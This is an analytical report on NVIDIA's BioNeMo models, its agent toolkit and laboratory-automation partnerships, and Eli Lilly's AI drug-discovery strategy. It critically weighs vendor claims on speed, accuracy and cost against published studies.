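Basecamp Research, a London company that collects DNA from organisms around the world, had introduced a family of models called EDEN. NVIDIA said they included "a system capable of precisely inserting large DNA segments", which is a long-standing challenge in genetic medicine. Standard CRISPR editing cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair it, which works well for disabling a gene but poorly for adding thousands of letters. If doctors could insert a whole healthy gene, one treatment might help patients with different mutations in that gene.

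EDEN designs enzymes that insert the new DNA. Whether they could become a treatment depends on how many cells receive the DNA, how often it lands in the wrong place, and whether doctors can get the enzymes into the right organ. NVIDIA gave no figures for any of these. Basecamp's early experiments were on human cells in the laboratory, so "capable" is a reasonable word for the results there, but the experiments don't show whether the method would work in a patient.

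NVIDIA made much more modest claims about two molecular design companies. It said that Boltz had launched a software platform called Boltz Lab and that Chai Discovery used BioNeMo to develop and run its models faster. Both claims are plausible, but neither is about the quality of the molecules.

The 2025 Boltz-2 paper reported that the model's predictions of binding strength approached the accuracy of detailed physics simulations and were about a thousand times faster. Chai reported the same year that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs tested for each. For half of the targets, at least one design bound. Genentech's system used far more tests per target, but it was meant to improve existing antibodies.

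If other laboratories can reproduce Chai's result, its models could replace a good deal of screening. Researchers would still need to test the antibody's safety and how long it lasts in the body. BioNeMo's contribution is hard to judge. Chai could presumably have built its models with other software, but it might have taken longer or spent more on computing.

Nvidia's boldest claim was that Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific, "can do six months of work overnight". Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in their paper, *Kosmos*, how they arrived at that figure.

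A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle, Kosmos's agents carry out up to ten tasks, analysing the data or searching the literature. Kosmos stores the results in a shared record and uses them to plan the next tasks. At the end, it writes three or four reports that link every statement to the code or paper behind it. A run lasts up to 12 hours, so it can finish overnight.

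The six-month figure is the opinion of seven academic groups that were working with Edison. They looked at the findings from a run of 20 cycles and estimated how long they would have needed to reach them. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

Mitchener and colleagues also calculated their own figure of 4.1 months. They assumed 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for each data analysis and 174 working hours a month. An average run covers about 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, which comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 of analysis, or 707 hours in total.

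Even 4.1 months probably overestimates the time saved. More than half of it is reading, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. An experienced researcher would also skip some of the analyses. The groups' estimates of the equivalent human time only about doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, though the number of cycles quadrupled.

To check accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to verify them without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The scientists found 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) for those from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for those that combined the two into an interpretation.

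The last group is small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But a drugmaker would act on interpretations, for example when deciding which protein to target. If a conclusion depends on three statements that are each 79.4% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about half the time. Someone has to check the work, and that time should be subtracted from the six months.

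Kosmos can still produce good science. In one test, the researchers gave it unpublished measurements from the brains of 17 mice, some of which had been cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the scientists who had collected the data, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the cells were not making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because measurements from a single point in time can't show the rate at which cells make these building blocks.

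Kosmos did none of the work with the mice, which is usually the slow part. Nvidia could more fairly claim that in 12 hours Kosmos can do data analysis and reading that its collaborators think would have taken them about six months, but that roughly one in five of its statements is wrong.

### The Agent Toolkit

NVIDIA (2026) announced the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, which lets AI agents use its models and libraries, at a biotech convention in San Diego in June 2026. A general-purpose agent such as Claude or Codex may correctly choose docking for a task but still pick the wrong model or send it a file in the wrong format. To prevent this, the toolkit includes written "skills", each of which describes a model's purpose, required inputs, expected output file and typical failures.

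Nvidia's *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery* gives the example of asking an agent to fold a short protein. The agent looks up the skill for OpenFold3, sends the sequence to the model, and checks the result. The model can run on Nvidia's servers or on the user's own GPUs. For a longer task, the agent might generate new molecules with one model, dock them to a protein with another, predict how tightly they bind, and discard those that would make poor drugs.

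NVIDIA said this could cut virtual screening "from days to minutes". The computing time depends mostly on the number of molecules and GPUs, which an agent does not change. The toolkit probably saves more time on setting up programs and moving files between them, work that can take a scientist days.

Nvidia tested the skills using Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agent completed about twice as many steps correctly per token with the skills as without them. This ratio measures efficiency more than quality, because it would double if the agent got the same number of steps right with half the tokens, or twice as many right with the same number of tokens. A step also counts as correct if the agent chose a suitable model and got the right kind of file back, even if the molecule in the file would never work. Newer models may need the skills less.

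NVIDIA acknowledges this limitation, writing that science, unlike programming, has no test suite "that turns green when a hypothesis is correct". It also advises users to check the biology before trusting a docking score. The toolkit makes the models easier to run for people without that training, so more of them may get a plausible score and not know what to check.

Nvidia said that more than 50 companies were already using the toolkit, and named Lilly among them. On the same day, Powell put the number at "nearly 50 partners", according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *BIO 2026 NVIDIA announces the BioNeMo toolkit for AI agents* (2026). Many of these partners are software companies connecting the toolkit to their own products, so the number is a better measure of how widely Nvidia is distributing the toolkit than of how many drug projects depend on it.

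The toolkit also works inside Claude Science, the Anthropic product that Novo Nordisk is testing. Scientists can describe a task in ordinary language, and agents will run models such as Boltz-2 or Evo 2, which works with DNA. Novo's scientists may therefore be able to use BioNeMo even if Novo has no agreement with Nvidia covering it.

### Why Nvidia gives the software away

Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware, so free software pays for itself if it leads people to buy more GPUs. The software can also be cheap to produce. Lee and colleagues trained RNAPro on eight GPUs, starting from a model that others had published. Nvidia would probably recover the cost if even one drugmaker bought a few extra machines as a result.

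Agents could increase demand for computing much further. An agent can run a docking program thousands of times overnight, while a chemist might run it a few times a day. Powell told the San Diego audience that every life sciences company "is about to become an agent builder" (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery*). If she is right, these companies will need far more computing, and most will buy or rent it from someone who uses Nvidia's chips.

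The terms for using BioNeMo vary by product. Users can download ReaSyn and RNAPro for free and use them commercially. To use the packaged version of OpenFold3, they have to join Nvidia's developer programme or subscribe to its business software, according to NVIDIA's *BioNeMo OpenFold3 NIM Overview*. Nvidia also runs some models on its own servers at no charge, but the company says this service is only for development and small tests, and NVIDIA's *openfold2* page warns that it may limit requests. A biotech company can therefore try a model for free, but it will need a subscription, its own GPUs or both once its projects depend on that model.

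Nvidia also invests in some of the companies it promotes. It bought $50 million of shares in Recursion in 2023 and had sold them by the end of 2025. Its venture capital arm, NVentures, has invested in Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories, and Terray Therapeutics, which uses AI to design small molecules. Nvidia named both in the January announcement without mentioning the investments. It benefits if their value rises, and also if they spend the money it invested on Nvidia chips, so its descriptions of them are best read as advertising, though the companies may well deserve the attention.

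With BioNeMo, a company with ten employees can run models that would otherwise require a team of engineers to install and maintain. Nvidia has also made models faster, which saves users money. It says its collaboration with the University of Washington made RosettaFold3, a structure prediction model, twice as fast as the previous generation. Many of the models are open-weight, so companies can keep their data private.

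The main risk of using BioNeMo is that it becomes hard to leave. In the model card for RNAPro, Nvidia lists only its own chips as supported hardware. The model runs on PyTorch, a common framework that also works with other manufacturers' chips, so a determined user could probably move it. But they would lose the parts Nvidia wrote for its GPUs and would have to check that the model still gave the same answers. A company with dozens of models connected by Nvidia's packaging and skills would have to do this for each one.

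Users can limit this risk by not tying their scientific work to Nvidia's versions of the models. Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 are also available from their developers, so a company could replace Nvidia's version and keep using the same model. Models that Nvidia developed itself are riskier to rely on, since it could stop updating them. For example, ReaSyn's list of ingredients is from October 2023, and suppliers often change their stock. Because Nvidia published the code, users could update the list themselves, but many small companies have nobody to do it.

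Lilly has more engineers than most BioNeMo users but is also making a larger commitment. If it trains the laboratory's models with Nvidia's code, it could still copy their parameters to another company's computers, but the training software would be harder to move because engineers will have spent years adjusting it to Nvidia's chips. If another manufacturer offered much cheaper chips in 2029, Lilly would have to decide whether the savings were worth rewriting and retesting the software. Nvidia's engineers would know the software best but would have little reason to help.

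## Thermo Fisher and the automation of laboratories

On the day Nvidia and Lilly announced their laboratory, Nvidia also announced a collaboration with Thermo Fisher Scientific to automate more routine laboratory work. Thermo Fisher sells scientific instruments, chemicals and software, runs clinical trials for drugmakers, and has annual revenue of more than $45 billion. Because many laboratories already own its equipment, the collaboration could eventually affect far more of them than just the Nvidia and Lilly laboratory in South San Francisco.

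The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Fierce Biotech's *Thermo Fisher Scientific teams up with Nvidia, TetraScience* (2026). They also did not name a product or give a date for one.

One of the three parts Nvidia described is DGX Spark, a desktop computer that would sit near the instruments and coordinate their work. Nvidia rates it at up to one petaflop with 4-bit numbers, about an eighteenth of the performance of one LillyPod GPU. Its 128 gigabytes of memory are enough to run many biology models but not to train a large one. A computer in the same room can respond to a problem within seconds, and the laboratory can send bigger jobs to the cloud.

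The second part is a set of agents built with NeMo, Nvidia's software for developing language models and agents. The agents would write protocols, run experiments and check the quality of the data. The third part would use BioNeMo tools to interpret the instruments' measurements.

The companies differ on how independent the agents would be. NVIDIA wrote that the agents could work "without continuous human intervention". Thermo Fisher promised only to "progressively increase" automation and to help scientists reduce manual steps. According to pharmaphorum's *NVIDIA announces Lilly, Thermo Fisher collaborations at JPM*, Powell said at the press briefing that the agents would flag anomalies, validate results and recommend adjustments before the next run. Agents that only recommend adjustments would leave the decisions to a scientist, and they could be useful much sooner than fully independent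 ones.

### A mass spectrometry run

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge and sorts them by their mass-to-charge ratio. Drug researchers often use one to measure how much of a compound is left in an animal's blood. A study like the one of orforglipron in rats, which drew blood eleven times from each of four animals, produces 44 samples.

In a laboratory of the kind Nvidia and Thermo Fisher propose, the work might go like this:

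1. A scientist asks for the compound's half-life. An agent writes a protocol, which includes samples of known concentration and "blanks" that contain no drug.
2. The scientist approves the protocol. A technician loads the tubes, and a pipetting robot prepares them.
3. The instrument measures about 70 samples, including the standards and blanks, at five minutes each. This takes almost six hours.
4. One blank comes right after a standard with 1,000 nanograms of drug per millilitre. It should read zero but reads 5. The agent flags it and suggests that 0.5% of the previous sample stayed in the tubing.
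5. The agent recommends a longer rinse and a repeat of the affected samples. The scientist agrees, and the next run starts with the new settings.

The error matters because the last blood samples contain the least drug. If a sample with 10 nanograms per millilitre followed one with 1,000, it would be measured as 15, and the drug would seem to stay in the body longer than it does.

Much of this is already automatic:

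| Step | Existing automation | New agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Saved templates | Draft the method and sample order | Choose the question, approve the draft |
| Preparation | Pipetting robots | Write the robot's instructions | Thaw, label and load the tubes |
| Run | Automatic injection and measurement | Watch the data as it arrives | Clean the instrument, replace worn parts |
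| Quality check | Alarms at fixed limits | Suggest a cause | Decide which results to reject |
| Next run | Repeats the same settings | Recommend changes | Approve the changes |

Current software can stop a run when a blank reads too high. The agent would also diagnose the problem and propose a remedy, which might save an experienced scientist an hour. It would save more time if the problem occurred at midnight and the agent could fix it without asking, but that requires much more trust in the agent. Agents would have little freedom in studies meant for regulators, because laboratories have to follow a validated method and document any departure from it.

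### What makes laboratories hard to automate

Instruments from different manufacturers often store data in different formats and accept commands in different ways. TetraScience, which converts such data into a common form, announced its own collaboration with Thermo Fisher in January. Pharma Focus Europe's *TetraScience Collaborates with Thermo Fisher Scientific to Advance Scientific Data and AI* (2026) describes the lack of well-structured data as a major obstacle to using AI in drug research.

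Controlling the instruments can be even more awkward. *Performance of a modular robotic cluster matches skilled human operators* (Sadhu, Schmittlein and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of robots from Multiply Labs, a San Francisco company that Nvidia also named in its January announcement. Multiply Labs and the manufacturer of one instrument had to develop a custom software interface for it. To operate another instrument, a cell counter, the robot presses the "RUN" button with a specially made attachment.

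Calibration is also a problem. Sadhu and colleagues had the robot draw 5.8 millilitres of liquid into a syringe, and on average it drew 5.62. After they corrected for liquid trapped in the tip, it drew 5.97, which was almost as far off in the other direction. Despite this error, the robot's draws varied slightly less than a person's. Volumes below one millilitre remain difficult because the amount also depends on the liquid's viscosity and the shape of the container.

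Handling can also affect the result. When the researchers counted cells at a low concentration, the robot's average count was about 5% lower than the manual one, and its counts varied more. They suggest several possible reasons for the extra variation, including a longer wait between drawing the sample and counting it, and a lack of mixing just before the sample was drawn. An agent given only the final counts could mistake such differences for a property of the cells.

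Agents can also repeat a mistake quickly. A chemist who enters the wrong dilution factor usually spoils one run. An agent that did this on 20 instruments, each measuring 200 samples a day, would produce 12,000 wrong results if nobody noticed for three days. All of them would be off by the same factor, so a search for outliers would miss them. In a closed loop, they would also become training data. The best protection is probably to include control samples that someone else has prepared and to keep their true concentrations from the agent.

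Even when an agent improves the settings halfway through a study, the change can create a batch effect, and the laboratory then has to measure some of the early samples again.

### Multiply Labs and digital twins

Multiply Labs builds robots that manufacture cell therapies. In the most common kind of cell therapy, a laboratory takes immune cells called T cells from a patient with cancer, modifies them to attack the cancer, grows more of them and returns them to the patient. Each batch is for one person, so a factory cannot save money by making larger batches. Skilled workers do much of the work by hand in cleanrooms.

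The company's robots use the same equipment as those workers, including an incubator and a centrifuge from Thermo Fisher. An arm on a rail moves bags, syringes and bioreactors (the vessels in which the cells grow) between instruments. Two Thermo Fisher employees helped write the 2026 study.

Before building such a system, engineers can test a virtual copy of it, called a digital twin. They enter the shapes and positions of the arm, the instruments and the containers into Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. The virtual arm then repeats a task with small changes, such as a bag a few millimetres out of place. If it hits a shelf, the engineers change its path and try again. Nvidia's *AI's Next Revolution* reports that Multiply Labs runs thousands of these trials and fixes "nearly all mechanical bugs" before using a real robot, but gives no data on how many problems remain.

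Simulators work best with rigid objects, and flexible tubing and living cells are much harder to model. Sadhu and colleagues describe stretching tubes so that the robot could fit them into sensors, and adding foam to stop a part rattling in the centrifuge. Engineers tend to discover such problems on the real machine.

The company also uses imitation learning, in which software learns a movement from recordings of a person doing it. Its chief executive, Fred Parietti, told NVIDIA that "we're literally training the robot on the exact video example of the best scientist". The published study used a simpler method to mix cells in a bioreactor. The researchers recorded one scientist's movements with a motion capture system and converted them into instructions for the arm. They did not test whether those movements were the best ones. They list imitation learning and digital twins among the tools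 they expect to use in future, so the study is little evidence of how much Nvidia's software helps.

The robot did about as well as people on most individual steps. It also made more than 350 connections between containers without any bacterial growth in the test liquid, even though the researchers had turned off the air filtration. But the groups were small. After the centrifuge step, more than 93% of the cells were alive in all four manual runs, compared with 83 to 97% in three robotic runs. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few runs the test could easily have missed a real difference. One robotic run appeared to recover 133% of the cells that went in, possibly because clumps had broken up and made more cells countable.

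Sadhu and colleagues call the system a research prototype. People still assemble and load the disposable parts, and the robot cannot yet do several of the last steps, including freezing the finished cells. It also has no dedicated sensors for leaks or blocked tubes. Most of the authors work for Multiply Labs, its partners or companies that sell cell therapy equipment.

### Are the 70% and 100-fold figures real?

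At the January briefing, Powell projected that these robots could cut the cost of making each dose of a cell therapy by 70% and produce 100 times as many doses per square foot, Fierce Biotech reported.

The first goes back to at least March 2024, when Multiply Labs announced a cost reduction of about 70% from "estimates based on industry data". The study behind that announcement, *Development of a robotic cluster for automated and scalable cell therapy manufacturing* (Melocchi, Schmittlein and colleagues, 2024), calls its cost analysis preliminary and bases it on the views of industry experts. The experiments covered only one stage of the process, growing the T cells.

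Later accounts sound more certain. In *Robotics transforms cell therapy* (2025), a release from Universal Robots, which makes the robot arms, the physician Jonathan Esensten says "we found a cost reduction of approximately 74%". Esensten worked on both studies, is a paid adviser to Multiply Labs and owns part of the company. NVIDIA puts the current cost at more than $100,000 a dose and the future cost at $25,000 to $35,000.

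A separate estimate is much lower. Weltin, De Graaf and colleagues (2026), in *Industrializing CAR-T cell therapy*, modelled a different automated system, developed in a research project called AIDPATH. This is how it compared with manual production:

| | Manual | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per product, one at a time | €63,000 | €57,000 | 10% lower |
| Cost per product, 12 at a time | €61,000 | €42,000 | 31% lower |
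| Products per square metre of cleanroom | 0.5 | 11.7 | 23 times as many |

Weltin and colleagues found that materials make up 55 to 70% of the total cost. Robots need roughly the same materials as people, so even if labour, equipment and cleanrooms cost nothing, automation would save at most about 45%, plus whatever the robots saved by spoiling fewer batches. The model leaves out viral vectors, the modified viruses that many manufacturers use to change the cells. These are expensive, and automation would not make them cheaper, so including them would reduce the percentage saved.

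Multiply Labs uses a different cost breakdown, in which labour accounts for up to half of the total. To cut costs by 70%, it would then need to remove nearly all the labour and save a good deal on cleanrooms and failed batches. This may be possible at an expensive factory with many patients, but 30% seems a safer estimate until a manufacturer publishes its actual costs.

The 100-fold figure is a target. Multiply Labs said in its own January release that it was "targeting up to 100x" as many doses per square foot as manual production. Cells spend most of the process growing, so the company stacks incubators and uses an arm that moves up and down to reach them. Parietti told The Medicine Maker that up to 36 bioreactors fit above one square metre of floor. That figure excludes space for the other instruments and for people to load them.

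Weltin and colleagues' 23-fold gain suggests that a very large improvement is realistic, but the figure depends heavily on the comparison. Their manual cleanroom makes one product at a time in 60 square metres, while the automated system makes 12 at once. A factory would also need enough patients to keep the system full.

Neither figure has much to do with discovering drugs. The price of a cell therapy also may not fall by 70%. Universal Robots gives prices of $300,000 to $2 million a dose, so a manufacturer that passed on all of a $70,000 saving would lower the price by less than a quarter.

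### What has come of the collaboration

Thermo Fisher and Nvidia do not appear to have released a joint product or published any results since January 2026. In June, Thermo Fisher (2026) introduced three new mass spectrometers and new software for interpreting their data, some of it using AI. It credited part of this to MSAID and Proteinaceous, two software companies it had recently bought, and did not mention Nvidia or DGX Spark. Instruments take years to develop, so the new spectrometers were probably nearly finished before the January agreement, but software for existing instruments could come sooner. Nvidia cautioned in its January release that many of the products described will be offered on a "when-and-if-available basis".

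Nvidia is one of Thermo Fisher's several AI partners. In October 2025, Thermo Fisher agreed to use OpenAI's models in its clinical trials business, according to *Thermo Fisher and OpenAI collaborate to accelerate drug development through AI integration* (Somers, 2025). *OpenAI and Thermo Fisher Scientific in Life Sciences Collaboration* (insideHPC, 2025) adds that the company will use the models in other areas, such as product development and customer service. The agreement could matter more to drugmakers than faster instruments would, but Thermo Fisher has promised shorter trials without saying how much shorter.

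In an article for Thermo Fisher's website, Somers also lists BenchSci, a Toronto company whose software searches published studies to help scientists choose experiments and materials. She describes the partners as complementary. Nvidia supplies the computing, OpenAI lets people query data in ordinary language, and TetraScience puts the data into a standard form. Thermo Fisher still has to make these tools work together on instruments its customers bought at different times.

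Nvidia also works with other laboratory equipment companies. Danaher, which competes with Thermo Fisher, announced plans in October for its first AI-powered autonomous laboratory (Danaher, 2026). Later that month, Robinson (2026) reported in *Danaher and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Science* that Danaher was working with Nvidia. The Swiss company Tecan has also announced that agents will be able to control its laboratory robots, with security provided by Nvidia's OpenShell software. A laboratory that wants agents to run its equipment may therefore be able to buy such a system from one of Thermo Fisher's competitors before Thermo Fisher sells one.

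## Lilly's AI research under Thomas Fuchs

Thomas Fuchs, who became Lilly's first chief AI officer on 21 October 2024, is responsible for connecting laboratories with AI models at the company. He also oversees AI in clinical trials, manufacturing, commercial work and internal administration, according to Medical Dialogues' *Eli Lilly appoints Thomas J Fuchs as Chief AI officer* (2024).

Fuchs made his name in computational pathology. Researchers in this field use AI on images of tissue samples to identify disease and predict its outcome, according to Mount Sinai's *Thomas J. Fuchs, DSc, Named Dean of Artificial Intelligence and Human Health* (2020). A scanner turns a thin slice of tissue into an image that can have billions of pixels, and a neural network searches it for cancer. In 2019 Fuchs and colleagues in New York reported training such a network on 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients.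 The network learned from the diagnoses already in the hospital's records, so pathologists did not have to outline each tumour by hand.

Fuchs had worked at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and NASA, and founded the cancer software company Paige, which has raised $125 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Eli Lilly snags chief AI officer from Mount Sinai*. The Org's *Thomas Fuchs* lists him as Paige's chief scientific officer from 2017 to 2020. He then spent four years at Mount Sinai in New York as dean of AI and human health. Most of this work was about diagnosing disease rather than designing molecules.

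Fuchs works alongside Diogo Rau, Lilly's chief information and digital officer. At the opening of LillyPod, Rau told Fierce Biotech that Lilly was "trying to escape the traditional pharma industry life cycle", in which a company's sales rise with one successful drug and fall sharply when its patents expire. Lilly is exposed to this risk because about two thirds of its revenue comes from tirzepatide. Rau hopes that AI will help Lilly find successors to the drug, but he also called the hype around AI "a serious threat to the research itself", because people will be disappointed.

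Rau and Fuchs disagree somewhat about how far AI will go. Rau wonders "how long we're going to be able to beat the machines". Fuchs thinks that curiosity will remain human and describes today's AI as "fabulous tools" without a will. Four months earlier, R&D World had quoted him as saying that Lilly was moving from using AI as a tool to embracing it as "a scientific collaborator". The work that Lilly has described so far fits the description of AI as a tool.

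### Dedicated models and data factories

Lilly expanded from eight GPUs to 100 and then to LillyPod, which could train a model the size of ESM3 in about a week. The same training would take ten weeks on 100 of LillyPod's GPUs and almost two and a half years on eight. With its original equipment, Lilly could adapt other people's models but could hardly have trained a large one itself.

Fuchs would like much more computing power. He told Buntz that LillyPod was "still quite modest" compared with the data centres other companies are building, and that medicine would be in "a totally different place" with 10% of the world's computing. This is hard to reconcile with his view that data is a limiting factor.

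The main parts of Fuchs's strategy for Lilly are to build specialised models for each task, produce experimental data on an industrial scale, and control the computers the company depends on.

"You need dedicated models," Fuchs said of drug research. He argues that language is comparatively easy to model because the human brain produced it over perhaps 100,000 years, while the machinery of a cell evolved over billions. But age alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since models have learned a great deal from protein sequences, which are just as old as that machinery.

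*AI for Biologists* (2026) reviews what such models have learned. Protein language models group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, even though developers never give them this information. The models can also predict which mutations will damage a protein, without training on data from mutation experiments. In one study, researchers used general protein models to improve antibody binding without training the models further for the task.

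Fuchs's other explanation, that text is plentiful and made of separate symbols, is more convincing. Proteins share both advantages, since they are strings of 20 kinds of amino acid and public databases contain huge numbers of them. Data on how a drug affects the liver are neither plentiful nor made of separate symbols.

Fuchs wants to make the rest of biology more like text, which he calls "the tokenization of biology at scale". His "data factories" would be highly automated laboratories that run huge numbers of tests outside the body. For example, a factory might give 10,000 compounds to the same type of cell, at the same dose, and photograph every sample with the same settings. A model could learn much more from these images than from 10,000 results that different scientists collected in different ways. But the tests would still use cells in plates, which don't fully show how a compound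 would affect a patient.

He also wants to use Lilly's records of failed experiments. He told Fierce Biotech that nobody could train an artificial scientist on published literature, "because that would only be the experiments that were successful". Suppose a laboratory made 200 molecules containing a certain ring and 20 of them worked. If it published those 20 and only five of the failures, a model trained on its papers would estimate the ring's success rate at 80%, when the true rate is 10%.

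Fuchs exaggerates a little, because papers often include weak compounds for comparison. Lilly's archive should still help with this problem, but how much will depend on the record-keeping. A failure from 1995, for example, is nearly useless if the chemist recorded only "inactive" and not the structure, dose and method. Old and new tests may also give different numbers for the same molecule, so somebody has to work out which results can be combined in one dataset.

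### The challenge from general models

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a paper challenging the idea that biology needs dedicated models. The paper, subtitled "Beyond Specialized Models", calls GPT-6 a universal foundation model for protein biology. The accompanying post, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported that these general-purpose language models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that some of the proteins had bound their targets in the laboratory.

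The main experiment was to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five human proteins and proposed minibinder shapes to fit them. For one target, IL-7Rα, the model suggested two ways the proteins could touch. It then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

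Specialised models did the next two steps. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids for each shape, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 then screened out weaker candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

Eighteen of the successes, more than half, were for a single target, IL-17A. Another target, TrkA, had only one, so a repeat of the experiment could easily find none for that target. The result still shows that a language model can propose useful protein shapes, but not how well it would do alone, because the specialised models helped select what was tested in the laboratory.

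OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer benchmarks. In this table, the first row is from the laboratory and the others are from those benchmarks:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing minibinders that bind | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Building a protein around a given feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
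| Docking small molecules | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a structure from a sequence, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The minibinder figures come from separate studies with partly different targets, so they can be compared only roughly. RFdiffusion also dates from 2023, and newer specialised models are better. A fair test would give GPT-6.2 and a current design model the same targets, screening software and number of laboratory tests.

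The docking result is impressive but may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI acknowledges that the structures in some of its tests were public, so the models could have seen them in training. DiffDock-L is also a fairly weak baseline, since AlphaFold 3 had already scored well above 50% on the same set of molecules in 2024.

In the last row, a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. OpenAI's model averaged 0.38, so it usually got the fold wrong, although dedicated models have largely solved this problem. This matters in drug research because chemists often start with a protein's sequence and need its structure before they can design anything to fit it.

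GPT-6 did better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. In that experiment, 85% of its designs for the protein MDM2 and 62% of those for VEGF-A bound their target. It also redesigned the binding parts of antibodies and antibody fragments, and about two thirds of those variants still bound. These tasks are much easier than inventing a binder, since the starting molecule already works. They are also common in drug research, where chemists often want to keep an antibody's binding while changing something else about it.

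Faisal reports that OpenAI did not publish how tightly the proteins bound, whether they had any useful effect, or whether they were toxic. The company calls the work a proof of concept, but it also reported that "an internal research model matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks", as quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). If that model improves as quickly as others have, its performance relative to specialized models could be quite different in a year.

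Anthropic had tried another approach in August, asking Claude to run a protein design project with whatever specialised models Claude chose to install. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside laboratories made and tested the designs, and 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. The targets differed from OpenAI's, so the difference between 27% and 11% does not prove that Anthropic's approach is better. But the results show that a language model can already manage such a project well when dedicated models do the design work.

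Training a general language model to produce protein structures can make it worse at other tasks. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to do this through an attached structure predictor. Its accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions then fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. Better training might avoid much of this loss. In the meantime, a drugmaker can keep the language model and the protein model separate and let one call the other, although a single model would be simpler.

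Even OpenAI offers a specialised product, GPT‑Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery that it introduced in April 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). GPT‑Rosalind is specialised in a weaker sense than Fuchs means, because it still works mainly by reasoning, writing code and using tools.

Fuchs was therefore broadly right in January that drugmakers need dedicated models, and they still do, at least for predicting structures and choosing designs to test. His case is weaker for generating designs. Whether he is right may matter less to Lilly than it seems, because its most valuable asset is its data. If general models overtake the specialised ones, Lilly could train an open-weight language model on the same archive of failed experiments.

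### The fragment that chemists reuse

The best example of what Lilly's own models have done is a small molecule. In January, Fuchs told Buntz that a model had generated "a new motif, a new fragment" that improved the molecule's properties. A fragment is a group of atoms within a larger molecule, such as a ring. Buntz reports that by June, Lilly was calling the molecule a promising candidate and its chemists were using the same fragment in molecules for other targets.

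Such a change can be valuable. Suppose a compound binds its target well but the liver breaks it down within an hour, always at the same ring. A chemist can try to replace the ring with one of similar shape that liver enzymes attack more slowly. Experienced chemists know dozens of common replacements, but a model trained on thousands of Lilly's past measurements might suggest one that none of them would have tried.

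The chemists have plenty of alternatives, so their reuse of the fragment is better evidence of its value than an executive's praise. The reuse also suggests that the fragment may improve something general, such as how well a molecule dissolves or how long it lasts in the body, because a fragment that only helped a molecule bind to a particular protein would seldom be useful elsewhere. Lilly has not confirmed this in its interviews with Buntz.

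Fuchs compares such discoveries to move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that there was about a one in ten thousand chance a human professional would play it. AlphaGo won the game that day, which showed that the move was playable. In drug discovery, a surprising fragment can improve a laboratory measurement within weeks, but learning whether the fragment was part of a good medicine may take ten years.

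In October 2025, Fuchs told NVIDIA that Lilly's models were helping chemists find "new motifs and configurations of atoms". In January, a month before LillyPod opened, he described a new fragment. If both remarks were about the molecule that Buntz presents as an example of research LillyPod makes possible, the model behind it ran on Lilly's earlier GPUs or on rented ones. The molecule would then reflect well on Lilly's researchers and data, but it would be a weak argument for buying a thousand GPUs.

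Neither Buntz nor NVIDIA names the molecule, its target or the disease it would treat. Without a name or structure, outsiders cannot match the story to a paper, patent or clinical trial. Lilly has an ordinary reason to keep the structure secret, since competitors could copy the fragment. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so if Lilly applied in late 2025, the structure would become public around mid-2027.

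Even then, a patent would probably not show how much the model contributed. To judge that, outsiders would need the measurements from before and after the change, and how many other suggestions chemists had tried without success. One good fragment in ten attempts would be remarkable, but one in 5,000 might be no better than the chemists' own ideas.

Lilly's other models are harder to assess. Buntz reports that the company is training foundation models on chemical, biological, clinical and manufacturing data, and some will go to other companies through TuneLab. In 2025 NVIDIA also listed biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), gene therapies, medical writing and medical image analysis as possible uses, mostly as things Lilly "can" do. Fuchs calls machine learning "the art of failing" and says that months of work often produce only a better understanding of the problem.

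### Nemotron and who sets the limits

Lilly's employees can use open-weight language models without limits on LillyPod. Fuchs announced on LinkedIn in June 2026 that these models include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He said Lilly was the first drugmaker to run Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own computers and called the model "blazingly fast".

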